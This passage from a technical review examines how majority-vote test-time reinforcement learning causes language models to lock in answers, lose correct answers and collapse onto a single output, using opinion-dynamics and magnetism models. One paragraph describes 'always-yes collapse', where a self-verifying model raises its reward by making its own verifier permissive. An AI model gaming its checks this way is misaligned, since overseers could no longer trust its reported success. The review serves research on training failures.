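Before training, they measured the kernel for each question and simulated each run 2,000 times with that kernel held fixed. They compared the simulations' forecasts with those of a logistic regression that used the starting gap, the largest probability and the entropy. The regression had the advantage of being fitted to actual outcomes, and it was tested on separate questions.

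The table gives Brier scores for forecasts of whether the initial leader won. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the leader won and 0 if it lost. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The comparison leaves out runs whose outcome was almost certain according to the simulation.

| Model | Runs | Simulation from the kernel | Logistic regression |
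|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2,002 | 0.149 | 0.224 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 917 | 0.143 | 0.227 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 418 | 0.117 | 0.183 |

On runs where the two leaders were expected to stay in front, the formula with B did nearly as well as the simulation, with scores within 0.002 of the simulation's. The version without B scored 0.269 for the Llama model, worse than a constant forecast of 50%. This is strong evidence that the kernel affects which answer wins, not just how fast it wins.

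The forecasts were better at ranking questions than at giving exact probabilities. They were overconfident for the two small models and underconfident for the larger one. Training also converged on an answer sooner than predicted, in 49% to 91% of the forecast number of updates, because the kernel grew late in training. By then the winning answer was already determined for most questions, so the growth had little effect on the outcome.

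Chance sometimes corrects a wrong majority. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the initial leader was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 questions. On these questions, the runner-up won 19.2% of runs with groups of four, 15.0% with eight, 14.7% with 16 and 11.8% with 32. These corrections became rarer in larger groups, but only gradually, as expected from the slow decline in σ̄.

Most runs stopped as soon as one answer reached 0.95, so they cannot show whether lock-in lasts. The 1,792 decided questions in which no other answer overtook the leader came from 14 sets of 64 questions, each trained twice for 300 steps with different optimisers, so they are weaker evidence than 1,792 independent runs would be. With two answers, a leader at 0.95 is 2.9 logits ahead, about 19 times σ̄√η at a step size of 0.1, so noise alone should almost never reverse the lead. Pressure from other questions could still reverse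 it in a longer run. The model that Shafayat and colleagues trained had probably locked in to other answers on many problems before it collapsed.

The tests also leave out free-form answers, long written reasoning, clipping and reference-policy penalties. Reasoning is the most important omission, because when a model reasons in writing, many different responses can lead to the same answer, and the answer no longer has a single logit that the researchers can measure in advance.

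### Correct answers that disappear

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual mathematics problems through ordinary TTRL runs, in which the models did write out their reasoning. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none in the last third of training. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the extinction window.

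Selecting problems that ended badly guarantees some decline, so the decline itself proves little. Its timing is more useful because it may let a trainer act early. Lin and colleagues propose the flip rate as a warning signal. It is the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, and it can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. In their runs, it typically rose early in training and then collapsed before accuracy visibly fell. For Llama on MATH-500, correct answers made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it collapsed.

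For a question with two answers and 64 votes per step, the majority should change half the time at an exact tie, 10% of the time at 60:40 and 0.1% of the time at 70:30. This flip rate therefore reaches almost zero while the losing answer still has substantial probability. It also falls when the correct answer is winning, so a low rate can show that one answer is taking over but not whether that answer is correct.

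Lin and colleagues found that 21.6% of problems "degraded" during training, while the models "learned" only 0.7%, a ratio of about 31 to one. They conclude that TTRL's gains are mostly sharpening on problems the models could already solve.

The definitions inflate this ratio. A problem counts as degraded if its accuracy averaged at least 0.5 over the first three checkpoints and was more than 0.2 lower over the last five. It counts as learned only if its accuracy rose from below 0.15 to at least 0.5. So a fall from 0.9 to 0.65 counts as degraded, while a rise from 0.2 to 1 is classed as no significant change.

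The pooled figure also depends heavily on one run, Llama on MATH-500, where 53.8% of problems degraded. That run accounts for about four-fifths of all the degraded problems. For Qwen3-4B on the same benchmark, 0.8% of problems degraded and 0.4% were learned.

Average accuracy in the Llama run is even harder to explain. TTRL reportedly raised the model's pass@1 on MATH-500 from 43.9% to 52.1%. Lin and colleagues argue that improvement on problems the model already solved hid the damage, but only 2.8% of problems stayed reliably correct. Weighting each category's average change by its share of problems gives an overall fall of about 36 points. The final model can't have both lost 36 points and gained eight on the same problems. The figures would be compatible if the reported pass@1 came from an earlier checkpoint.

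Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that the length of training matters. In their run, TTRL raised the same Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 40.3% to 57.4% at the final checkpoint. That run had about a third as many updates, though other settings also differed. Severe degradation may therefore be specific to long TTRL runs.

The lock-in law also makes it unlikely that noise caused most of the degradation. A degraded problem started with at least half of its responses correct, so the correct answer was normally in the lead. Noise could overturn that lead only if a single wrong answer had nearly as much support, and more than half of the benchmark's problems can hardly have started that close. If the count of degraded problems is right, the main cause is more likely to be influence between different questions through shared parameters.

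### TTRL-Guard

Lin and colleagues designed TTRL-Guard to act while a correct answer still has support. When the majority answer to a problem changes often, the method gives that problem less weight in the update. For example, a flip rate of 0.4 over the last five steps reduces the problem's weight by 20%, or by 44% if one answer also has more than 60% of the current votes. In the lock-in law, this amounts to a smaller step size, which makes the initial leader more likely to win. The method therefore helps protect the initial leader from losing by chance, whether or not that answer is correct.

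While the flip rate is above 0.3, the method also rewards losing answers that received at least a quarter of the responses. This small bonus helps preserve a correct runner-up, but equally popular wrong answers receive it too. Once a contested problem has settled, meaning that the majority answer has averaged more than half of the responses over five steps, the method skips 70% of its updates. This slows the model's convergence on that answer, whether or not it is correct.

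The table gives average pass@1 over four mathematics benchmarks, in per cent. The last column shows the better of two other methods for dealing with wrong majorities.

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | TTRL-Guard | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.3 | 24.1 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.3 | 42.3 | 45.5 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 59.7 | 59.5 |

TTRL-Guard beat plain TTRL on average for all three models, but it clearly beat the best alternative only for Qwen2.5-7B. The largest relative gain that Lin and colleagues highlight, 54% on AIME 2025, is a rise from 15.6% to 24.1%, equivalent to solving two to three more problems out of 30.

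The method seems to prevent losses more than it helps the model solve new problems. For Llama on MATH-500, it reduced the share of problems that degraded, including milder cases, from 60.2% to 28.0%, while the share learned rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. Pass@1 rose by 5.2 points, much less than the drop in degraded problems would imply, so these counts have the same problem as the earlier ones.

Skipping updates also made each training step 29% faster for Qwen2.5-7B. Lin and colleagues expect the method to work best when the untrained model is right 30% to 70% of the time. They warn that settings tuned on one dataset may fail on another, which is a serious drawback because the method is meant for questions without answer keys.

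## How questions influence one another through shared parameters

A language model trained on thousands of questions at once can end up giving the same answer to all of them, even to questions for which that answer had almost no support at the start. Modeling this outcome with opinion dynamics requires correspondence (b), in which the questions are the agents and the kernel is the network connecting them.

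With two possible answers to each of N questions, the expected change in question i's logit in one update is

(η/N) Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ F(zⱼ).

Here F(zⱼ) is the drift that question j would have if the model trained on it alone, and Kᵢⱼ is how far a gradient step on question j moves the logit of question i. The kernel corresponds to DeGroot's weight matrix, but its entries can be negative, and it weights the questions' drifts instead of their opinions. If Kᵢⱼ were zero for every pair of different questions, each question would evolve separately, and the size of the training set would affect only how fast they evolve.

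### Stable with 128 questions, unstable with 512

The size of the training set affects whether training collapses, not only how fast. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the majority-vote reward on random subsets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 questions, drawn from a collection of about 17,000. Runs with 32 or 128 questions stayed stable. In runs with 512 or more, the majority-vote reward kept rising while fewer and fewer of the rewards matched the true answers. Across three random seeds, all of the 512-question runs collapsed and none of the 32-question runs did.

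Every run had 600 updates of 32 questions each, or 19,200 questions counting repeats. Training on a set of 32 questions therefore used each one 600 times, while training on a set of 16,384 used each about once. The experiment changes the number of questions and the number of repeats together, so it can't show which matters.

The largest run is still the clearest evidence that questions influence one another. A question that appears once gets one update of its own, which is far too little to make the model settle on an answer. Any later change in its answer distribution came from updates on other questions.

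He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of questions causes local overfitting, while training on a large one shifts the whole policy. In support, they found that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model reached only 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512. A simpler reason for the small shift is that the 32-question run quickly reached near-unanimous votes, which largely stopped training. Even when the initial majority was wrong on nearly all of the 32 questions, training improved accuracy on AIME 2024, which wasn't in the training set.

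### One answer for everything

Shafayat and colleagues' model ended up answering every mathematics problem with 1. Similar collapses happen outside mathematics. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 questions from physics, chemistry and biology. Majority voting helped for a while, but after about 500 updates performance collapsed as the policy converged towards a single output. At 64 questions per update, the model had seen each question about 31 times by then. Of the models they tested, only those specialised in mathematics improved under majority voting.

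A model that always answers 1 earns full reward under a majority vote, but so does a model that has settled on a different answer for each question. The reward alone therefore doesn't explain why a model comes to give the same answer to every question.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a different kind of training, in which a model checks its own responses against a list of requirements. The paper warns of "always-yes collapse", in which the model says Yes to almost every item. Part of the explanation is that the generator and verifier share parameters, so an update can raise the reward by making the verifier more permissive instead of improving the responses. Yes earns more than No on every item, so the model has a direct incentive to say it everywhere. A majority vote doesn't favor any answer in advance, so something else has to push the model toward one.

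### Ding's model: separate learning against shared learning

Ding locates the cause in directions of parameter space that move all answers the same way, such as a bias towards short answers or towards a particular number. The simplest version gives question i the logit

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ is a parameter that affects only that question, v is a parameter that all questions share, and λ is the strength of the coupling.

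Each update draws B of the N questions and averages their gradients. Question i is in the batch with probability B/N, so uᵢ moves by ηF(zᵢ)/N on average. The shared parameter receives a gradient from every question in the batch and moves by ηλ⟨F⟩, where ⟨F⟩ is the average drift over all questions. Moving v by some amount moves every logit by λ times that amount. Altogether,

expected change in zᵢ = (η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ² ⟨F⟩.

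A larger training set weakens the question's own term but leaves the shared term unchanged.

Now suppose that half the questions favour one answer, at z = a, and half favour the other, at z = −a. Their drifts cancel, so ⟨F⟩ is zero and the shared parameter stays put. If sampling noise then shifts every logit by a small amount w, the average drift becomes

½ [F(a + w) − F(a − w)] ≈ F′(a) w.

When F is rising at a, the questions on the favoured side push harder than those on the other side, so the shift grows. When F is falling at a, the shift shrinks.

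For groups of three, where F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), the drift rises with z only while |z| is below ln(2 + √3) ≈ 1.317, which means that both answers have probabilities between 21% and 79%. Questions in this undecided range therefore amplify a common shift, while more confident ones damp it.

The questions don't stay undecided, because a grows at the rate (η/N)F(a). The shift meanwhile grows at the rate ηλ²F′(a)w. Dividing one rate by the other removes time from the problem:

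d(ln w)/da = λ²N · F′(a)/F(a).

Integrating from the initial confidence a to the edge of the window gives the logarithm of the total growth,

Λ = λ²N · G, with G = ln[F*/F(a)],

where F* ≈ 0.096 is the drift at the edge. If noise starts the shift at size δ, it must grow by a factor of roughly 1/δ to overturn the questions that favour the other answer. The critical number of questions is therefore

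N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G).

Adding questions makes collapse more likely because each question gets a smaller share of the updates and stays undecided longer, which gives the shared shift more time to grow.

For example, if λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, each question's leading answer starts at 62%, F(a) = 0.0576, and G = 0.514. In Ding's simulations, collapse begins at Λ ≈ 2.64, when the shift has grown 14-fold. The formula gives N_c = 2.64 / (0.01 × 0.514), or about 514 questions, and the simulated threshold was 536. With 128 questions, the shift less than doubles before the window closes.

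The resemblance to the threshold in He and colleagues' runs, which lies between 128 and 512, is a coincidence. Ding chose λ = 0.1 for the simulations and didn't measure the coupling in a pretrained language model.

### The Curie–Weiss magnet

The same kind of instability occurs in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which every atom has a spin that points up or down and is influenced by the average of all the other spins. Above a critical temperature, up and down spins balance, and any small excess fades. Below it, a small excess in either direction turns more spins the same way, and the material magnetizes in a random direction. In Ding's comparison, the questions are the spins and the shared shift is the magnetization. The sign of the average of F′ determines whether the balanced state is stable.

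A training run is unstable only while enough questions are undecided, whereas a cold magnet stays unstable until its spins line up. A shift can therefore start to grow during training but stop once too few questions remain undecided. So besides a condition for instability, the theory has to compare how fast the shift grows with how fast questions are decided.

### Simulations

Ding simulated the model with actual sampling and voting. The initial majority was right on 80% of questions, and training generally continued until every question had left the window. In runs that collapsed, the majority-vote reward reached 0.999 and accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the level of guessing. Near the threshold, runs with identical settings collapsed with some random seeds and not with others.

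| What varied | Range | Critical number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling λ | 0.035 to 0.28 | 5,750 to 60 |
| Initial confidence a | 0.15 to 1.1 | 189 to 8,740 |
| Batch size, at a fixed step size | 8 to 128 | 355 to 765 |
| Group size K, with GRPO | 3 to 16 | 548 to 1,557 |

The coupling and the initial confidence matter most, as the formula predicts. Populations that started outside the window, at a = 1.4 or more, never collapsed, and no answers changed even in much longer training. With Adam, the kind of optimiser normally used to train language models, the threshold was about nine times higher than with plain gradient descent.

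The undecided questions in a mixed population limit how well it resists collapse. When 30% of questions started at a = 0.3 and the rest at a = 2, collapse still occurred, but only with more than about 14,700 questions.

Shared parameters can also protect a model from collapse. If learning one question makes the model more confident in its current answers to the others, all of them leave the window sooner. In the worked case, collapse should become impossible at any size once this protective coupling is about a fifth as strong as the harmful one. In simulations with a protective coupling of a quarter and up to 32,768 questions, no run collapsed.

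Larger groups raise the threshold in Ding's model, but in language-model runs, He and colleagues found that groups of 16 or 32 collapsed sooner than groups of four or eight. These results are compatible because the threshold and the speed of collapse are different quantities. Under plain REINFORCE at a = 0.5, the slope F′ is 0.096 for groups of three and 0.135 for groups of five. Larger groups therefore close the window earlier but make the shift grow faster while it is open. With 17,000 questions, a run may be far above the threshold for any group size, so only the difference in speed would be visible.

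### Equal passes or equal updates

Most of Ding's simulations gave every question the same number of passes, while He and colleagues gave every run the same number of updates. The theory can explain their result only if it holds for equal numbers of updates. The table applies the equations above to the worked case, with a batch size of 32 and the simulations' step size of 4.

| Questions | Times each appears in 600 updates | Largest Λ, unlimited updates | Largest Λ, 600 updates |
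|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 128 | 150 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 512 | 37.5 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 2.2 |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | 84 | 2.3 |

Small sets still come out as stable, since their questions leave the window within the 600 updates. For large sets, Λ levels off because the questions have hardly begun to sharpen and the shared shift grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. With these settings, a large set would reach 2.64 after roughly 700 updates. The exact figure means little for a language model, but the pattern gives a testable prediction that sets of 2,048 and 16,384 questions should collapse after nearly the same number of updates.

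Another test would distinguish Ding's explanation from the simpler one that small sets are safe because training on them soon stops. Ding suggests training in small blocks but has not tried it. For example, a model could train on 16,384 questions in blocks of 128, settling its answers to each block before starting the next. This should be safe if collapse requires many undecided questions at once, but the model should still collapse if all that matters is how much it has been updated.

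### Tests on a small Transformer

A real network has many shared directions, and its kernel changes as it learns. Ding therefore trained small two-layer Transformers to decide whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. After a short warm-up with labels, the networks were right on 82% to 92% of inputs, and Ding then trained them by majority vote without labels. Ding tested 22 combinations of network and settings on seven training-set sizes, with six seeds per size, for a total of 924 runs.

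Ordinary Transformers reproduced the effect of training-set size. One never collapsed in six runs with 16 questions, but collapsed in all six with 512 or more. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a network less certain of its answers, also made collapse more common.

Ding then removed the shared direction. The modified network runs on both the original input and a copy with its two halves swapped, then subtracts one output from the other, so any parameter change that raises both outputs equally cancels out. None of the 168 runs with this design collapsed. Adding the shared direction back as an output bias restored collapse. It occurred in 335 of 336 runs when the coupling through the bias was at least as strong as a question's effect on itself.

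The zero collapse rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Exchanging the halves of an input always flips this network's answer, so it can't give the same answer to every possible input, regardless of training. The results with the bias are better evidence, because intermediate bias strengths produced intermediate rates of collapse. But the bias restores both the coupling between questions and the network's ability to give the same answer to every input.

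Forecasts were much less successful. Ding measured each network's kernel and initial logits before training and fed them into the simulation, without fitting anything to the outcomes. The forecasts matched the majority outcome in 71% of the combinations of settings and training-set size, while always predicting collapse would have matched in 73%. The simulation did rank the runs well. In pairs where one run collapsed and the other didn't, it assigned the higher risk to the collapsed run about 87% of the time. Much of that success came from distinguishing the networks without a shared direction. Among ordinary Transformers, the forecasts matched 67% of outcomes, compared with 81% for always predicting collapse.

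Nearly all the errors were missed collapses. In 43 combinations the theory predicted stability but the network usually collapsed, and the reverse happened once. The worst case was an ordinary Transformer so confident at the start that its G rounded to 0.000. The theory predicted almost no risk of collapse for it, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

Changes in the kernel explain some of the misses. In one modified network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 during the first pass through the data, while the harmful coupling only halved. But the kernels of the ordinary Transformers changed little, so this can't account for the 17 collapses. Other shared directions or chance imbalances in small training sets may be responsible. When Ding added a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced, the network stopped giving one answer everywhere but began following a different rule unrelated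 to the task.

The tests support the claim that shared directions can cause collapse, and they show that collapse is more likely with more questions and less certainty. They don't justify declaring a training run safe on the basis of its initial kernel.

### Coupling between related questions

Ding's shared direction affects all questions alike. In a language model, influence is probably stronger between similar questions, such as two problems that use the same theorem. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls this semantic coupling and studies it in training with an answer key, where several solutions may be correct.

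The argument concerns one update on question q and its effect on a related question q′. The update raises the logits of correct solutions that appeared in the sample for q. Because gradients on related questions point in similar directions, it also raises the logits of the same kinds of solution on q′. Correct solutions missing from the sample get a smaller increase, and since probabilities add up to one, they can lose probability on both questions. The imbalance is worst when the sample contains the same solution many times.

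A small classifier with four labels (cat, dog, Persian and Siamese) illustrates this. It trains only on Persian cats, and both "cat" and "Persian" are rewarded. The classifier eventually settles on one of these two correct labels, and sampling noise decides which. Larger groups delay the settling. Meanwhile, its accuracy on Siamese cats falls, and it falls faster when groups are larger or when Siamese features overlap more with Persian ones.

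The Siamese result is weaker evidence for spreading collapse than it seems. "Siamese" is a wrong label for a Persian input, so the reward correctly discourages it. Any classifier trained on only one of two similar classes would probably forget the other, even if it kept using both correct labels for the class it was trained on.

The formula also explains less about similarity than the experiment suggests. Fan and colleagues assume that moving from q to q′ weakens all the relevant kernel entries by the same factor, which cancels when they compare sampled with unsampled solutions. In the formula, the similarity of the two questions therefore determines how far the logits on q′ move, but not which solutions gain most.

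The analysis is still useful because it gives some structure to the influence network between questions. Groups of related questions could collapse onto a common answer or method while the model's outputs stay varied overall. Ding's single coupling constant can't describe this kind of collapse, and a check that only counts how often each answer appears overall can't detect it.

### Wrong votes that cancel

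*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, a gradient study by Wilson, Huang and Huang, suggests that a wrong vote on one question does not damage many others, although such damage would be expected if questions influence one another this strongly. The researchers computed the gradient of each response on five models and compared the update from majority votes with the update that true labels would have produced from the same responses.

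The cosine between two updates measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Even two updates from true labels point in different directions if they use different questions, because much of each gradient is specific to its question. A fair test therefore splits the questions in half and checks whether the update from votes on one half matches the update from true labels on the other half as closely as the true-label updates from the two halves match each other.

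| Model | True labels with true labels | Votes with true labels | Corrected for sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The last column estimates the cosine for an unlimited number of questions, and sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. For every model, the estimate is consistent with votes and true labels giving the same expected direction. The uncertainty is larger for the Llama models, about ±0.07.

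A wrong vote does little harm because it barely affects its own question. In batches of 64 or more, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 of the questions in the comparison had a wrong majority, but the update from the votes was still expected to raise the probability of a correct response on 82% of them.

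What matters is whether the errors share a direction. Let R be the size of the sideways part of the vote's update, relative to the update from true labels. Wilson and colleagues show that

R² = ε · (sₑ²/s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

Here ε is the share of questions with wrong votes, and B is the number of questions in the batch. Errors have typical size sₑ and average pairwise alignment ρₑ, and true gradients have typical size s_g and average pairwise alignment ρ_g. If errors are unrelated, ρₑ is zero and R shrinks as the batch grows, however many votes are wrong.

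Suppose half the votes are wrong, errors and true gradients are equally large, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to the measured value for questions with a correct majority. Ignoring any difference in length along the true direction, the update is off course by these angles:

| Batch size | Unrelated errors | Errors as aligned as the true gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16° | 28° |
| 2,560 | 6° | 27° |

A larger batch removes most of the deviation in the first case and almost none in the second.

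Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true labels for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the corrected cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a common rule, which targeted the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, lowered it to 0.29. When the rule flipped about 31%, the cosine fell to −0.13, meaning the update pointed partly backwards. This test is the strongest part of the study because only the pattern of errors changed. The errors of real majority votes were about as unrelated as those of a random reward.

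The main comparison leaves out questions whose sampled responses were all wrong or all right, since true labels give no update there. When all the responses are wrong, a vote still rewards one of the wrong answers. Including all the questions for Qwen3-4B-Base left the estimated direction almost unchanged, at 0.985, but raised R from 0.43 to 0.75. A hard training set therefore adds a lot of noise to the updates, even if the noise has no common direction.

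### Whether both accounts can hold

Ding's model starts from the same cancellation that Wilson and colleagues measured. In a balanced population, the questions' pushes on the shared parameter add up to zero. Collapse begins when noise moves that parameter and the pushes stop cancelling. Unrelated errors early in training therefore don't rule out a later collapse. It is still unknown how a small shift in the parameter affects the errors' alignment.

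An answer key and a vote respond to that shift differently. Under plain REINFORCE, an answer key gives each question a drift of p(1 − p) towards its correct answer. Suppose the model favours the correct answer on a share f of the questions, equally on both sides of Ding's balanced population. A shift w then changes the average drift by

−(2f − 1) F(a) w with an answer key, and +F′(a) w with majority votes.

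In the worked case with f = 0.8, the coefficient is −0.035 under the answer key, which pulls the shared parameter back, and +0.096 under the vote, which pushes it further. Before the shift, the average push is zero under both, so comparing update directions at that point would show no difference in the shared parameter.

This also suggests why accuracy rises before it falls. Suppose the network has another shared parameter that makes the correct answer more probable on every question. With 80% of majorities correct, votes push that parameter in the right direction from the first update, at 0.6 times F(a). The harmful shift has to grow from noise, so it is small at first, but it grows exponentially.

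Wilson and colleagues found a slight common direction in the vote's errors over time. Across nine successive training steps, the average cosine between errors from different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for true gradients. Unrelated errors should accumulate roughly as the square root of the number of steps, which is an exponent of 0.5. The vote's errors accumulated slightly faster, with an exponent of 0.594, compared with 0.540 for errors with randomised signs.

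That is the kind of seed Ding's theory requires, but it isn't evidence of runaway growth, since the exponent hardly changed as they added steps. Their training runs lasted only 26 steps, whereas the collapses in other studies took hundreds. Tracking the alignment of errors through an entire collapse would test the two accounts together. If Ding is right, the alignment should rise before accuracy falls.

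The two runs in the gradient study had already diverged by step 20, even though their gradient directions matched. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% in the run that used votes as labels and to 84.5% in the run that used true labels. Matching directions at each step therefore don't guarantee similar results over a whole run.

When a small training set is repeated, the same wrong answers return with the same questions, and their errors add up across updates instead of canceling. Wilson and colleagues identify this as a situation in which majority votes should fail. Yet He and colleagues' 32-question runs were the safest and their 16,384-question runs the most dangerous, the opposite of what this reasoning alone predicts. Unanimity probably protected the small sets. After enough repeats, the model's sampled answers to a question all agree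 on the same wrong answer, and the question stops producing updates, so its error stops accumulating. The collapse of the large sets needs a different explanation, and amplification of a shared shift could provide one.

Rahman and colleagues came close to separating the effect of wrong labels from the effect of feedback. They replaced some of the true answers to 2,048 questions with the model's own most frequent wrong answer and kept these labels fixed. Changes in the model couldn't alter the labels, so the feedback loop in Ding's model was missing. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, although each question was used about 15 times. Llama models deteriorated at 50%. However, these runs lasted about 500 updates, roughly the point at which Qwen2.5-3B collapsed under majority voting, so they don't prove that fixed labels would prevent a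 later collapse.

Keeping the labels fixed also weakens the update in the true direction. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled their model's responses using majority answers from the original model. These answers were nearly as accurate as current votes, with a correct majority on 33% of questions compared with 35%. But they produced only 63% of the update in the true direction that true labels would have produced, while current votes produced 98%.

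## Polarization: confident answers that stay divided

A majority vote fully rewards a confident model whether its answers vary between questions or are all the same. Starnini and colleagues separate two properties of a set of opinions that help distinguish these outcomes. Extremeness is how far opinions lie from neutral, and polarization is how far they lie from one another. For a model's answers, extremeness amounts to confidence, which majority voting raises in both outcomes, but only the model with varied answers is polarized.

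*Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (Dandekar, Goel and Lee, 2012) defines a process as polarizing if opinions diverge more at the end than at the start, where divergence is the sum of squared differences between linked agents' opinions. Suppose a model answers "yes" to one question with probability 0.62 and to another with probability 0.38, a squared difference of about 0.06. If training makes the model always give its more likely answer to each question, the squared difference rises to 1. By this definition, training polarizes the answers even though the more likely answer to each question stays the same.

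### Between questions, but not within one

The majority-vote reward allows this kind of division because it compares a response only with other responses to the same question. If the model settles on "no" for one question, its reward for that answer does not fall when it settles on "yes" for a neighbouring question.

Two strong answers to a single question can't persist in the same way, because they compete for the same probability and a small lead for either one tends to grow. With groups of three, plain REINFORCE and a step size of 0.1, the expected updates widen a lead of 50.25% to 49.75% to 73% to 27% in about 380 updates, and sampling noise usually breaks the tie sooner. The average reward is also lower at a tie. In groups of eight, it is 0.64, compared with 1 after lock-in.

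Repeated training runs can end on opposite answers to the same question if the model starts near a tie between them. This is easy to confuse with a divided model, because physicists use "bimodal" in two senses. As Starnini and colleagues point out, a bimodal distribution of opinions means that a population has two camps. In work on voter models, the word often describes the number of agents holding an opinion at different times, and two peaks mean that the population is nearly always close to one consensus or the other. A plot of final probabilities from many runs, with peaks at 0 and 1, is bimodal in the second sense, and every run behind it may be unanimous.

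Collapse across questions can also stop partway. Ding measures the imbalance Φ, which is 0 when equal numbers of questions favour each answer and 1 when all favour the same one. Near the critical number of questions, some simulated runs froze at values of Φ between 0 and 1.

### Bounded confidence needs a distance

The best-known explanation of lasting camps is that people ignore views too far from their own. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, every agent moves to the average of all opinions within a distance ε of its own:

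xᵢ(t+1) = mean of xⱼ(t) over all j with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε.

In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, agents meet in random pairs. If their opinions are within ε of each other, each agent moves towards the other by at most half the distance between them.

Suppose five agents hold opinions 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.80. Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule with ε = 0.25, the lower three and the upper two ignore each other, so after one round they settle at 0.20 and 0.75 and stay there. With ε = 0.45, the agents at 0.30 and 0.70 influence each other and draw the two groups together, and all five agree on 0.41 after three rounds. *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) gives the general result that the process stops after finitely many rounds, with any two final opinions either identical or more than ε apart. For large populations that start evenly spread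 between 0 and 1, Starnini and colleagues put the threshold for consensus at about 0.2 in the Hegselmann–Krause model, if everyone can hear everyone else, and at 0.5 in the Deffuant–Weisbuch model.

For most final answers, there is no useful way to measure the distance between them. The numbers 34 and 36 are close, but the vote checks only whether two answers match. If all different answers count as one unit apart, the opinion model can behave in only two ways. With ε below 1, agents listen only to those who already agree with them, so nothing changes. With ε of 1 or more, they average with everyone, as in DeGroot's model. Starnini and colleagues add that even when the distance between texts can be measured, averaging the texts may be meaningless.

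Bounded confidence also fails to reproduce how majority-vote training makes a model more certain than it was at the start. Banisch and Olbrich (2017), in *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback*, note that bounded confidence cannot drive a population to the extremes, because averaging always reduces diversity locally. In the example with ε = 0.25, the camps end up less extreme than the outermost agents were at the start.

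Some label-free rewards compare more than the responses' final answers. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) groups sampled outputs by meaning, putting two outputs in the same cluster if each implies the other, and trains the model to reduce the entropy over clusters. This extends voting to prose answers, but an output is either in a cluster or outside it, so the clusters act like separate answers with no distances between them.

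*CoRE* (Mehrish, 2026) comes closer to bounded confidence. It links responses in a graph, with links that combine answer agreement, similarity of reasoning and the model's confidence. It then applies replicator dynamics, a rule from evolutionary game theory that repeatedly gives more weight to responses that resemble other heavily weighted ones. Suppose the correct answer is 36. Three responses give 36 and resemble one another with strength 0.9, while five give 34 and resemble one another with strength 0.4. Ignoring self-similarity and links between the groups, the starting scores are 0.9 × 2/8 = 0.225 and 0.4 × 4/8 = 0.20, so the correct minority gains weight and wins. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 points over the untrained model, against 20.4 for majority voting. CoRE doesn't preserve a division between groups, because it still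 picks one group as the label.

Adding a distance between answers would not be enough to preserve two answers to one question. An isolated camp in a bounded-confidence model keeps its members, but answers in training share a fixed total probability. A smaller cluster therefore shrinks whenever the reward favours a larger one, even if neither cluster's answers count towards the other's reward. Two clusters could coexist only if both received the same reward.

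### Biased assimilation is a form of sharpening

Dandekar and colleagues start from psychological experiments in which people with opposing views read the same inconclusive evidence and came away more extreme. In their model, xᵢ is agent i's degree of support for one side, between 0 and 1. The agent gives extra weight to support for the side it already favours:

xᵢ(t+1) = [wᵢᵢxᵢ + xᵢᵇsᵢ] / [wᵢᵢxᵢ + xᵢᵇsᵢ + wᵢᵢ(1 − xᵢ) + (1 − xᵢ)ᵇ(dᵢ − sᵢ)].

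Here wᵢᵢ is the weight on the agent's own opinion, dᵢ is the total weight on its neighbours, and sᵢ is the weighted sum of their support. The bias b controls how selectively the agent listens, and b = 0 gives DeGroot's model.

With no weight on the agent's own opinion, the rule is simpler in terms of odds:

new odds = (old odds)ᵇ × (odds among neighbours).

If b = 2 and the neighbours' support stays fixed at 60%, an agent that starts above 40% support ends at full support, and one that starts below 40% ends at none, even though both see the same evidence.

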